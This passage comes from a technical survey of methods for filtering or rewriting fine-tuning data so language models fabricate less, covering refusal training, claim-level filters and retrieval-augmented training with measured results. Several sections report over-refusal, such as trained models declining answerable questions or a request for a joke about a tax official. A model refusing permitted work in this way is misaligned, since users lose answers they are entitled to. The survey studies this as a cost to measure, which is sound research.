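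Two filters then decided which questions to keep. Both used a separate classifier that estimated the probability that two answers contradicted each other. The researchers discarded a question if the answers given with the passage had an average contradiction score above 0.5 when compared with the preferred answer, because the preferred answer was then unreliable. They also discarded it if the answers given without the passage averaged below 0.5, because the model already knew the answer.

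GPT-4 then judged the models' truthfulness on 200 questions about other articles. Training on the filtered questions gave better results than training on all of them for the models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, but not for the one with 13 billion. The filtered set had gone through two filters and the full set through neither, so some of the improvement may have come from removing unreliable answers rather than known questions.

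This is consistent with the case for the correctness filter, because ordinary SFT on an unknown fact trains the model to guess, whereas a preference pair directly trains it against its own fabricated answer. But both answers in the pair are specific claims, so the method gives no example of declining to answer.

### How refusals spread

A model trained to refuse some questions will also refuse others it could have answered. On Kang and colleagues' account, refusals will spread to questions that resemble the failed training questions, including some that look unfamiliar but that the model can answer. In the relabelling experiment with PaLM 2-S, the model declined 41% of questions at early stopping and 44% after 50 epochs, with no gain in precision.

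Over-refusal can be worse on a new dataset. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on all ten samples over-refused 16% of the time on trivia questions like those in its training set and 24% of the time on questions from a different dataset. A developer who measures over-refusal only on the training topics may therefore underestimate it.

Some apparent over-refusal is harmless. If the original model correctly guessed that a village was in Poland, a new model that declines the question loses a correct answer but reflects its actual knowledge more accurately. To avoid counting lucky guesses, it makes sense to measure over-refusal on questions that the original model answered correctly many times under varied prompts.

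Mistakes in the knowledge test do more damage with refusals than with deletion. If the test wrongly fails a question, dropping it costs one useful example, while relabelling it teaches the model to withhold a fact it has. A developer could therefore use three groups:

- Keep the gold answer if the model often gets the question right.
- Use a refusal if the model fails in every one of many samples.
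- Drop the questions in between.

This rule follows from the evidence on borderline questions, but none of these experiments tested it.

Reinforcement learning makes it easier to adjust the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controlled this trade-off. Moderate rewards greatly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. Careful supervised training on refusals before reinforcement learning could help the model decline when it should.

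### Controls to run

A filtered training set differs from the original in size as well as in content. If both train for the same number of epochs, the filtered run has fewer training steps, which could reduce forgetting by itself. A random deletion of the same size tests for this. Suppose a model fails 3,600 of 10,000 training questions. The developer could compare five training sets:

| Training set | Gold answers to known questions | Gold answers to unknown questions | Refusals |
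|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6,400 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Filtered | 6,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Random deletion | 4,096 | 2,304 | 0 |
| Refusals for failed questions | 6,400 | 0 | 3,600 |
| Refusals for random questions | 4,096 | 2,304 | 3,600 |

If the filter works only by shortening training, a model trained on the filtered set should do no better than one trained after deleting the same number of questions at random. If unknown questions are useless but harmless, it should do no better than a model trained on the full set. If it does better than both, the filter is probably removing something harmful. Gekhman and colleagues' main deletion experiment did not include the random-deletion comparison.

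The random deletion should remove as many questions of each type as the filter does. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the effect of knowledge with the effect of topic.

Comparing against random refusals shows whether a model has learned when to decline or only to decline more often. If refusals for failed questions work as intended, they should give higher precision than random refusals when the model declines equally often.

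The most useful missing comparison is between a model trained on the filtered set and one trained on the set with refusals for failed questions. Gekhman, Zhang, Yang and their colleagues all compared refusal training with training on gold answers, so their results don't show how often a model trained on filtered data would invent a location for Benedict. To find out, a developer would need to test both models on questions they can't answer, with a prompt that allows them to decline, and count fabricated answers separately from refusals.

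## Filtering long answers claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes facts the model has learned with facts it hasn't, so a single pass or fail for the whole answer is too coarse. Becker and colleagues split 3,467 answers from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced set of conversations, into single checkable statements, or claims, averaging 18.5 per answer. When they tested the claims on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, only about a third of the answers passed on every claim. A developer who discarded the rest would lose about two-thirds of the dataset to remove the 13% of claims that failed.

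### Scoring a long answer

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the usual score for long answers. A person or a language model splits the answer into claims and checks each one against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia:

Score of one answer = claims the source supports / all claims in the answer

FActScore checks individual claims rather than whole sentences because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A model's score is the average share of supported claims across the prompts it answers. On biographies, ChatGPT scored 58% overall, ranging from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

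Min and colleagues point out that this score measures precision, not recall, so a biography with three safe claims can outscore a detailed one. They left refusals out of the average. Becker and colleagues used the same name for a score that counts a refusal as fully supported. If a model declines half the prompts and gets half its claims right on the rest, it scores 50% under the original definition and 75% under Becker and colleagues' definition.

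### Training on the model's own answers

One way to keep unknown facts out of the training data is to have the base model write the answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, first tried this on biographies with Llama 2 7B. The model's biographies scored 55.4% with retrieved documents in the prompt and 39.1% without them. But after fine-tuning on the biographies written with documents, the model scored 35.7%, compared with 37.9% after fine-tuning on those written without them.

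The gap was much larger in preference training. When the document-based biographies were the preferred answers and the model's own were the rejected ones, the score dropped to 23.5%. When both answers in each pair were the model's own, ranked by FActScore, it rose to 41.6%. Yeo and colleagues built their preference pairs much like the first set, so their method may make long answers less accurate.

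FLAME applies the idea to a general training set:

1. A language model decides whether each prompt needs a factual answer.
2. For each prompt that does, the developer finds the five most similar prompts in the dataset and shows them to the base model with their human answers.
3. The base model writes ten answers, which replace the human one.
4. All other prompts, such as requests for stories, keep their human answers.

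With Llama 2 70B, this raised the score on biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. The average biography lost about seven wrong claims (from 26.8 to 19.5) and only about one correct one (from 21.1 to 19.9). The score did not improve on another set of factual prompts.

Becker and colleagues could not reproduce the gain on Qwen 3 4B, where FLAME scored 33.4% and ordinary SFT 34.1%. A 4-billion-parameter model probably makes more mistakes in its own answers than a 70-billion-parameter one, and FLAME trains on those mistakes. FLAME removes facts that only the human writer knew but keeps the base model's guesses.

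Their Evidence Rewrite method adds a check for this. The base model writes an answer and then a longer version of it. A stronger model splits the longer version into claims, checks each claim against Wikipedia passages, and writes a new answer from the supported ones. If too little is left, it writes a refusal. A lucky guess would still pass, because the base model said it and Wikipedia supports it.

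### Cutting claims the model finds improbable

UNIT-cut starts from the human answer and removes the claims about which the model is most uncertain. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, measured uncertainty from the model's probabilities for each token. The difficulty is that a low probability may only mean that the model would have worded the claim differently. So a second model compares each likely alternative with the original token and sorts it by whether it keeps the meaning, contradicts it or does neither. The score for a token is then:

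probability of same meaning / (probability of same meaning + probability of contradiction)

For the claim "Scott McGrew is a journalist", the model might follow "Scott McGrew is a" with "journalist" at 30% probability, "reporter" at 10%, "plumber" at 40% and "well-known" at 20%. "Reporter" has the same meaning as "journalist", "plumber" contradicts it, and "well-known" is left out of the calculation. The score for "journalist" is therefore 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5. The claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of the scores of all its tokens.

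UNIT-cut removes the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset, and another language model joins each answer's remaining claims into fluent text. If no claims remain, an apology replaces the answer. Because the cut-off is relative, it removes a quarter of the claims whether the model has learned nearly all of them or almost none.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on long human answers to questions from seven fields. UNIT-cut raised the share of true claims in biographies from 50% to 71%, but the gain for Qwen 2.5 14B was only five points. These models trained for just three epochs and still benefited from a filter, whereas early stopping nearly removed the need for one with PaLM 2-S. GPT-4o, instructed to ignore whether the answers were true, usually judged the filtered models' answers less informative.

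The uncertainty score suits lists of independent facts better than reasoning. If a solution wrongly states that a = 3 and then correctly adds 1 to get b = 4, the second step can look certain because it follows from the first, so Wu and colleagues applied the score only to information-seeking prompts.

They also tried keeping the uncertain claims and listing them in a note at the end of the answer. The trained models learned to write such notes, but the notes were poor at identifying false claims. The share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged averaged only 50% to 55%, where chance is 50%. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) also keeps the risky claims, but weakens the training on those words.

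### Selecting whole answers by familiarity

NOVA keeps or drops whole examples, but it ranks them instead of marking each one pass or fail. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had the base model answer each prompt several times. They measured how widely the answers were spread in the model's internal representations and how many belonged to the group whose meaning best matched the training answer. Dividing the count by the spread gives a familiarity score, which is high when the model's answers agree with one another and with the training answer.

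They then averaged each example's familiarity rank with its quality rank, which was based on scores from a model trained on expert preferences. Llama 3 8B scored 50.5% on biographies when trained on the top 5% of Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, compared with 41.9% when trained on the full dataset. Both models answered every prompt, so the gain did not come from refusals.

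However, training on less data may explain over half of this gain. Three selection methods that ignore familiarity scored about 47% after training on 5% of the same data. Ranking by familiarity alone gave the best factual score, 55.6%, but lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 64.6 to 48.6.

NOVA still can't separate the good and bad parts of one answer. It also counts two answers as equivalent only if each implies the other, which two biographies of the same person will rarely do. I expect this part of the score to work better for short answers.

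### Questioning the model about each claim

Recall Rewrite, from Becker and colleagues, comes closest to applying the correctness filter to each claim. A stronger "teacher" model, gpt-5-mini, does everything except answer the questions:

1. The teacher splits the human answer into claims and separates those that need stored knowledge from the rest, such as opinions and simple inferences.
2. It writes five questions about each claim that needs knowledge.
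3. The base model answers each question twice, at a temperature of 0.5.
4. The teacher judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. The claim stays if at least two questions have a supporting answer and at most two have a contradicting one.
6. The teacher rewrites the human answer without the claims that failed, or writes a refusal if too little is left.

The filter requires two supporting questions because a single question might give away its own answer. It allows two contradicting ones because a vague question can have several correct answers.

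Consider the claim "Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596", from an answer about Poland's capital in 1640. Seven of Qwen's ten answers supported it. The other three named Lwów, Kraków and Lublin:

| Questions | Supporting answers to each | Contradicting answers to each |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the five | 1 | 1 |
| The other two | 2 | 0 |

All five questions have a supporting answer, so the claim meets the first condition. But three have a contradicting answer, one more than the rule allows, so the teacher removed the claim. This was arguably a mistake, because a separate claim that Warsaw was the capital in 1640 had already passed. The new information was the year, which Qwen got right in nine of its ten answers. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed because its questions named Kraków.

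The rule is strict when a model's other answers contradict the claim and lenient when they are merely unrelated. If the ten answers are independent, the chance that a claim passes is:

| Share of answers that support the claim | If the rest contradict it | If the rest are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | over 99% |
| 80% | 75% | over 99% |
| 50% | 10% | 98% |
| 30% | 1% | 82% |

For a fact that the model sometimes gets wrong, Recall Rewrite is thus far stricter than SliCK's lenient pass mark.

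The filter passed 79% of the claims that needed knowledge. Many of the removed claims were true. For example, the training answer correctly gave dark matter as 85% of all matter, but Qwen gave 27% in all ten of its answers, so the teacher deleted the figure and kept the rest of the explanation. But Qwen never contradicted 19% of the removed claims. Some of these failed because of their wording, such as a claim about "large language models" when Qwen's answers mentioned only "language models".

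### Comparing the methods on one model

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on each version of the OpenAssistant data and had it write 500 biographies. The counts of unsupported claims below are approximate, worked out from the share of claims that Wikipedia supported:

| Training data | FActScore, refusals counted as 100% | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
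| Standard SFT | 34.1 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 4 |
| FLAME | 33.4 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 39.9 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 43.1 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 76.4 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite's 42-point gain over standard SFT comes mostly from refusals. Excluding them, as Min and colleagues did, lowers its score to about 52%, compared with 34% for standard SFT. That comparison still overstates Recall Rewrite's advantage, because its model refused to write about many of the most obscure people. For the 248 people whom both models wrote about, 56% of Recall Rewrite's claims were true, compared with 49% for standard SFT. Averaged over all 500 prompts, this improvement accounts for only about 4 of the 42 points.

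However, the Recall Rewrite model mostly declined to write about people whom the standard model got wrong. The standard model wrote about 248 of these 252 people, and for 224 of them fewer than 40% of its claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. Only one of these biographies, that of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was mostly right.

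Whether Recall Rewrite is better than UNIT-cut depends on how heavily false claims are penalized. If a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses p points, Recall Rewrite scores higher when p is above about 0.6. Below that, UNIT-cut scores higher, because it removed nearly a third of the false claims while losing almost no true ones.

The effects were smaller on WildHalu, a set of 500 prompts about subjects such as software, places and medicines. Recall Rewrite raised FActScore from 74.4% to 84.1% and refusals from 2 to 55. Eight of those refusals were on subjects the standard model got mostly right, including the blood thinner Lovenox, about which all 21 of its claims were true. With OLMo 3 7B, another open model, the biography score rose from 35.2% to 56.6%, and refusals rose from 3 to 120.

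Questions about things that don't exist give a more direct test of fabrication. In one such test, the Recall Rewrite model declined 66% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 44% for the standard model. But 29% of its refusals were to questions that had answers, compared with 21% for the standard model.

### Separating refusals from the removal of claims

Recall Rewrite removes claims from the training data and also turns 302 of the 3,467 answers into refusals. When the researchers limited the training set to 100 refusals, the model declined only 66 biographies and its FActScore was 49.7%. Wikipedia supported 44% of the model's claims, slightly less than UNIT-cut's 45%, and the model made far fewer supported claims than UNIT-cut. Much of Recall Rewrite's apparent advantage over UNIT-cut on biographies therefore depends on how many refusals the training data contains.

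A further experiment held the refusals fixed. Three training sets had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The only intended difference was the share of known claims among those that needed knowledge. The results are for the 500 biographies:

| Known claims in training | FActScore, refusals counted as 100% | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
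| 100% | 69.9 | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 38.7 | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 38.4 | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

This is good evidence that unknown claims in long answers cause fabrication, because the number of refusals in training can't explain the difference. But the effect is not gradual, since a training set with half its claims unknown was almost as bad as one with all its claims unknown.

The refusals may explain this. In the fully known set, the model never trains on an answer with claims that failed the test, so it can learn to decline whenever it lacks the facts. In the half-known set, it trains on both refusals and confident answers that rely on facts it lacks, so it has no consistent rule to learn. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that refusals work when they are assigned to unfamiliar questions but work badly when assigned at random.

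The experiment had no training set with between 50% and 100% known claims, the range that matters most to developers. The original OpenAssistant data falls in this range, since 79% of its claims that needed knowledge were known. It is therefore unclear whether a filter that leaves 5% of unknown claims in place would keep most of the benefit. The answers also got shorter, from 16.5 claims to 12.6, as the share of known claims fell, and the researchers did not control for this.

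### True text against text the model believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) separates whether a claim is true from whether the model believes it, two properties that the correctness filter combines. The experiments used chat versions of Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters each. The training text came from either Wikipedia or the model itself. One filter kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, and the other kept those that a probe of the model's activations classified as true.

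The researchers gave the training answers the same number of claims in every condition. These are the results for Mistral on biographies:

| Source of training text | Claims kept | True claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 29.6% | 1% |
| Wikipedia | No filter for belief | 54.9% | 27% |
| Wikipedia | Those the probe accepted | 66.9% | 32% |
| The model | A random selection | 53.4% | 29% |
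| The model | Those Wikipedia supported | 69.5% | 28% |
| The model | Those the probe accepted | 76.6% | 29% |

Much of the improvement over the original model comes from writing less. Mistral's biographies averaged 63 claims before this training and 10 to 13 afterwards, so even a random selection raised the score by 24 points. But the trained models wrote biographies of similar length and had similar refusal rates, so the differences among them are more informative than Recall Rewrite's jump from 34.1% to 76.4%.

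The two Wikipedia conditions are the closest match to the correctness filter. All the text was true, and removing the claims that the probe rejected raised the score by 12 points. Similar gains, from 6 to 30 points, appeared in nearly every combination of model and subject. The exception was Llama 2 on biographies, where the probe rejected every claim and left nothing to train on.

Training worked best on the model's own text filtered by the probe, even though that text contained more false claims than the text checked against Wikipedia. The advantage over the Wikipedia check was 7 points for Mistral on biographies and almost nothing for Llama 2 on film and book plots. Some of this advantage may come from vagueness, because claims that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed than those that only Wikipedia supported, and vague claims are easier to get right.

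These results also help explain FLAME's mixed record. Randomly selected claims from the model's own text gave better results than Wikipedia text in six of nine combinations of model and subject, and worse in three. After the check against Wikipedia, the model's own text did better in all nine. Using the model's own answers seems reliable only when something removes the errors.

The comparison between sources has a flaw. The researchers had ten generated texts for each person but only one from Wikipedia, so they trained for ten times as many steps on the Wikipedia text. More repetition gives a model more chances to learn unknown facts, and PaLM 2-S lost accuracy when it learned such facts. The extra training could exaggerate the harm from true text, but it doesn't affect the comparison between filtered and unfiltered Wikipedia text.

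### Side effects and cost

Becker and colleagues found little loss of general ability with Recall Rewrite. Across four tests of coding, arithmetic, instruction following and common misconceptions, the model averaged 68.9%, compared with 69.8% after standard SFT.

The fall in instruction following, from 57.5% to 54.3%, came entirely from refusals. The Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly creative ones, including a request for a joke about a tax official. It learned this from refusals to similar prompts that the teacher had put into the training data. The arithmetic score fell by 2.3 points without any refusals. The researchers attribute this to chance variation between training runs, but every model trained on an altered dataset scored below the one trained on the original, so rewriting may slightly reduce arithmetic performance.

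The teacher's work on 3,468 examples cost $43.98, or about 1.3 cents each, and more than half was spent writing the questions. At the same rate, a million examples would cost about $12,700. The base model must also produce about 115 short answers per example. A large developer could afford this, but UNIT-cut is cheaper because it needs no questions, only the model's token probabilities and a rewriting step.

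Relying on a teacher also introduces errors unrelated to what the base model knows. In 7 of the 302 refusals, the teacher had removed no claims. One of these refusals replaced a correct answer to a logic puzzle about pizza. In another 107, the teacher had removed no more than a quarter of the claims that needed knowledge. Over half of the refusals with so little removed replaced answers containing code, such as a program for a number sequence that the teacher rejected over one claim about how to number the terms. A developer could prevent the clearest mistakes by forbidding a refusal when every claim has passed, and could have people read a sample of the remaining refusals before training on them.

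## Questions that come with retrieved documents

Many assistants search for documents before answering and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). To train such models, developers often take existing questions and answers and attach documents to them. The gold answer may be in the documents, in the model's weights, in both or in neither. A model that never learned that Benedict is in Hubbard County can still answer correctly if a document contains that fact, so testing the model's memory no longer shows whether the question is safe to train on.

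### Four cases

The documents in these examples are invented:

| Where the answer is | Example | Test without documents | Test with documents | What training on the gold answer teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | "Who founded Science of Mind?", with a biography naming Ernest Holmes as the founder | Pass | Pass | To give the answer, from either source |
| Memory only | The same question, with an article that doesn't mention the founder | Pass | Usually pass | To ignore unhelpful documents and answer from memory |
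| Documents only | "Where is Benedict located?", with an entry placing it in Hubbard County | Fail | Pass, if the model reads the entry correctly | To find answers in documents |
| Neither | The same question, with an article about Pope Benedict | Fail | Fail, except for lucky guesses | To make up an answer that seems to have a source |

When the model already knows the answer and the document also contains it, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the document, even if the citation is also correct. In the experiments of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, which the researchers link to models finding a source for an answer after the fact. To check, a developer could change the answer in the document, such as a founder's name, and see whether the model's answer changes too.

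### What each test misses

The test without documents rejects every question in the "documents only" case, although these are the questions retrieval is meant to help with. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) sorted about 17,000 test questions into the four cases for Llama 2 7B, using three Wikipedia passages per question. A filter based on memory alone would discard 77% of the questions, and the passages contained the answer to more than half of those. The memory test was strict, apparently requiring ten correct answers out of ten, so a more lenient test would discard fewer questions.

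They also trained a model using the memory test alone, teaching it to answer the questions that passed and refuse the rest, even when the documents contained the answer. It then correctly answered only 23% of the "documents only" test questions, down from 62% before this training. Dropping the questions that failed the memory test would probably do less harm than teaching the model to refuse them, but it would still remove the examples that teach the model to read the documents.

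The test with documents has the opposite fault, because it accepts answers that the documents don't support. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the documents lacked the necessary information. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require combining several facts, 55% of the questions had inadequate documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 50% of those correctly, and 83% of the others. At these rates, 646 of every 1,000 questions would pass a test with documents, and 274 of those would have inadequate documents.

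Memory explains many of these passes, but not all. Some questions had only two possible answers, and some documents supplied one missing fact that the model could combine with others it had learned. The pattern remained after Joren and colleagues excluded the questions the models answered correctly without documents.

Whether a correct answer from memory is a problem depends on the product. Developers of a general assistant want such answers. In a system that answers questions about a company's own policies, they are a fault, because the user expects answers to come from those policies. Training on correct answers from memory teaches the model to fill gaps from memory, which may be wrong on other questions.

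### Running both tests

A developer can separate the four cases by running both tests and checking the documents directly:

1. Ask the question several times without documents.
2. Have a separate model check whether the documents support the gold answer.
3. Ask the question several times with the documents, in the format that the training data will use.
4. Choose the training target from the table below.

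| Documents support the answer? | Passes without documents? | Passes with documents? | Target if the system must rely on documents | Target if it may also use memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Yes | Gold answer | Gold answer |
| Yes | Either | No | Gold answer, after a check for errors | Gold answer, after a check for errors |
| No | Yes | Either | Refusal | Gold answer |
| No | No | Yes | Refusal | Drop the question |
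| No | No | No | Refusal | Refusal |

This procedure combines the lessons of several studies, none of which tested all of it. Its second row keeps questions that the correctness filter would drop, because the model may just have read the documents poorly. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a model that needed to identify Louisa Goldman's husband. One of its documents described a man born "to Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman", but the model concluded that there was no information about her husband. Training it to refuse here would reinforce the mistake, while training it on the gold answer could teach it to read more carefully. However, if the answer takes more steps than the model can manage, it may learn to guess instead.

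### Checking the documents

Searching the documents for the gold answer is quick but unreliable. "Hubbard County" could appear in an article about a village other than the one in the question, and a document could give the answer in other words. Sun and colleagues compared string matching and GPT-4o with the majority verdict of three people on 100 examples. String matching agreed with the people 76% of the time and GPT-4o 93% of the time. GPT-4o and the people disagreed, for example, on a question about which currency to take to the Bahamas. The passage said that the government introduced Bahamian dollar notes in 1966, which GPT-4o accepted as an answer and the people did not.

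Joren and colleagues instead check whether the context is sufficient to answer the question. They define it as sufficient if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in it. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition with 93% accuracy on 115 difficult cases that people had labelled.

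This check doesn't need a gold answer, so it also works on live questions from users. But it can accept the wrong documents when used to select training data. An article about a different Benedict, in Kansas, would be sufficient to answer the question, but it would not support "Hubbard County". Training on that pair would teach the model to contradict its documents. A developer who has the gold answer should therefore check whether the documents support that specific answer.

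Some retrieved documents can also support the gold answer while others contradict it. For *Finetune-RAG*, Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) built 1,653 examples that each paired a true document with a fictitious one, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers based only on the true one. Accuracy rose from 77% to 98%. The test questions came from the same dataset, so the model may have learned to recognise how its fictitious documents were written, which would be little help with an honest but outdated report.

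### Letting the model write the answers

Finlayson, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training an LLM for RAG?*, had the model write its own training answers and used the gold answers only to choose among them. They started with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 3 and an existing dataset of instructions, human answers and retrieved documents:

1. The model proposes system prompts and refines them by scoring the answers they produce against gold answers.
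2. Using the best prompts, the model writes answers both with and without the documents.
3. Under a prompt telling it to refuse, it also writes refusals.
4. The model then acts as judge. It sees the gold answer and picks the most correct candidate, or a refusal if no candidate matches. It does this as a knockout tournament, because it struggled to compare many candidates at once.
5. The winner replaces the human answer in the training set.

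The documents stay in the training prompt, whereas FLAME's early experiment trained a model to reproduce document-based answers without them. The researchers used the winning answers for SFT and, separately, for preference training with a losing candidate as the rejected answer. For comparison, "ordinary retrieval training" means SFT on the human answers with the documents in the prompt. These are average percentages over nine question-answering datasets:

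| Model | Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None (starting model) | 75.9 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Ordinary retrieval training | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| 8B | Own answers, SFT | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| 8B | Own answers, preference training | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 70B | None (starting model) | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| 70B | Ordinary retrieval training | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| 70B | Own answers, SFT | 80.1 | 79.2 |
| 70B | Own answers, preference training | 77.1 | 84.8 |

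Recall here is the number of correct answers divided by the sum of correct answers and refusals where the documents contained the answer. The 8B and 70B models were graded by different models, so their scores are not directly comparable.

SFT improved precision over ordinary retrieval training by only 1.4 points for the smaller model and 4.9 for the larger one. The larger model gained precision partly by refusing 7 percentage points more questions than the starting model did. It answered 67.9% of all questions correctly, compared with 70.0% after ordinary retrieval training and 72.7% after preference training.

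The difference was much larger when the researchers took the documents away:

| Training | Precision with no documents | Precision with eight documents |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Ordinary retrieval training | 44.5 | 79.9 |
| Own answers, SFT | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| Own answers, preference training | 71.1 | 81.9 |

Ordinary retrieval training lowered the model's precision by 25 points when it answered without documents, and a developer who tested only with documents would not have noticed. Training on the model's own answers avoided most or all of this loss.

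Finlayson and colleagues take their results as evidence that developers should avoid adding new facts after pre-training. The results fit that view, but the method also replaces badly written answers, which could also explain the benefit. The human answers included summaries, and models trained on them sometimes ignored the question. One such model, asked when the Orleans hotel in Las Vegas was built, replied that it is a hotel and casino in Las Vegas, although its document gave the opening date. A useful comparison would keep the human answers to questions the model can answer and use refusals for the rest. If that worked as well as the original method, the benefit would come from not training the model on facts it doesn't know, rather than from better writing.

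The method also has two weaknesses for a system that must rely on its documents. A correct answer written without the documents can win the tournament, which teaches the model to give that answer even when the documents it is shown may not support it. A refusal can also win when the documents contain the answer but the model failed to find it. After SFT on its own answers, the 70-billion-parameter model still refused many questions it could have answered, as the starting model had answered 54% of the refused questions correctly.

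### A different target for each case

Sun and colleagues used the four cases to build preference pairs:

| Where the answer is | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Gold answer | Refusal |
| Memory only | Gold answer | Refusal; wrong answers given with the unhelpful documents |
| Documents only | Gold answer | Refusal; wrong answers given with or without the documents |
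| Neither | Refusal | Wrong answers given with or without the documents; the gold answer |

In the "neither" case, the model learns to prefer a refusal even to the correct answer, in line with the argument from imitation.

The researchers applied this to models that other teams had already trained to cope with unhelpful documents. These are the results for one based on Llama 2 7B, tested on questions drawn from three datasets:

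| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Memory only" questions answered correctly | 76.3% | 68.9% |
| "Documents only" questions answered correctly | 61.7% | 52.8% |
| "Neither" questions refused | 0% | 65.0% |
| Refusals that were justified | – | 61.7% |
| Overall score | 46.2% | 64.1% |

Before this training, the model never declined a question. Afterwards, it declined about two-thirds of the questions it had no basis for answering, but 38% of its refusals were of questions from the other three cases.

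The overall score may make this trade look better than it is. It counts refusals in the "neither" case as correct and gives no credit for right answers there. The strict memory test counts a fact as not learned even if the model recalls it in nine attempts out of ten, so "neither" includes some questions that the model could usually answer.

When the researchers chose targets by the documents alone, the overall score reached only 58.9%, mainly because the model refused more questions it could have answered from memory. Most of those refusals would be correct in a system that must rely on its documents, so this simpler division may work better there.

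The results depended heavily on the share of training pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal, and 70% worked best. At 10%, the model almost never refused, and at 90% the overall score fell to 51.1%. The rejected answers mattered too. After SFT on the preferred responses alone, the model refused 81% of the "neither" questions but correctly answered only 37% of the questions in the other three cases.

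### Documents that support part of an answer

A long answer can fall into several of the four cases, because the documents may support some of its claims and not others. In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) studied this in ClimateGPT, a 7-billion-parameter model for questions about climate change. When the model had documents in its prompt, they supported only 30% of its claims. The same documents supported 25% of its claims when it answered without seeing them, so it was barely using them.

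The training data was a likely reason that the model added claims its documents didn't contain. Documents chosen by senior experts supported 93% of the claims in the gold answers, but for open-ended questions written by non-experts, the documents supported only 43%. The non-experts had given only web addresses for their sources, and a program later picked one passage from each page. That passage often covered only part of the gold answer, so the model was trained to write claims that the passage didn't support.

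The researchers removed about 3,300 examples with attached documents and trained the model again. The documents then supported 57% of its claims, and on a second measure, the share of fully supported answers rose from 6% to 34%. The filter was imprecise, since about 1,000 of the removed examples had answers that were 91% supported. When the researchers also removed tasks such as summarising a text given in the prompt, support fell back to 49%. Those tasks seem to teach a model to stick to a text, even without a search system.

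A finer filter would check each claim against the documents, but the checker must not be too strict. On a separate set of climate claims, the researchers' checker rejected nearly all the unsupported ones but accepted only 21% of the ones people considered supported. For example, it didn't accept a passage about many species in the Arctic and elsewhere as support for the claim that global warming threatens polar bears with extinction. The true level of support in ClimateGPT's answers may therefore be higher than 57%, and a developer who filtered with this checker would lose many good examples.

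Thulke and colleagues suggest searching for new passages that support each claim, instead of discarding the example. This would move a question from "neither" to "documents only", and the example would then teach the model to answer from the passages rather than guess. They have not tested this.

### Refusals when the right document is missing

Replacing some gold answers with "I don't know" may not be enough to teach a model to refuse when its documents are inadequate. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, with documents in the prompt. In two of the three training sets, they replaced 400 of the gold answers with "I don't know":

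| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Gold answers only | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| 400 refusals, on random questions | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| 400 refusals, on questions with insufficient documents | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

Even with the best placement of refusals, the model declined to answer less often than it had before any fine-tuning. The experiment's design may explain much of this. About 56% of the questions in this data had insufficient documents, or roughly 1,100 of the 2,000, so some 700 of those kept their gold answers. The model therefore saw more examples of answering without support than of refusing. The researchers also chose the checkpoint with the most correct answers, which favours guessing.

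It would be clearer to train the model on the same question with and without the right document. Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* that if the training questions about a topic always come with the right document, the model learns to rely on documents for that topic. If the right document is always missing and the target is still the gold answer, the model has to memorise the fact and may learn to ignore documents. They trained on each question both ways, always with the gold answer as the target, because they wanted the model to learn new facts. A developer who doesn't want to teach new facts could make the target a refusal whenever the right document is missing.

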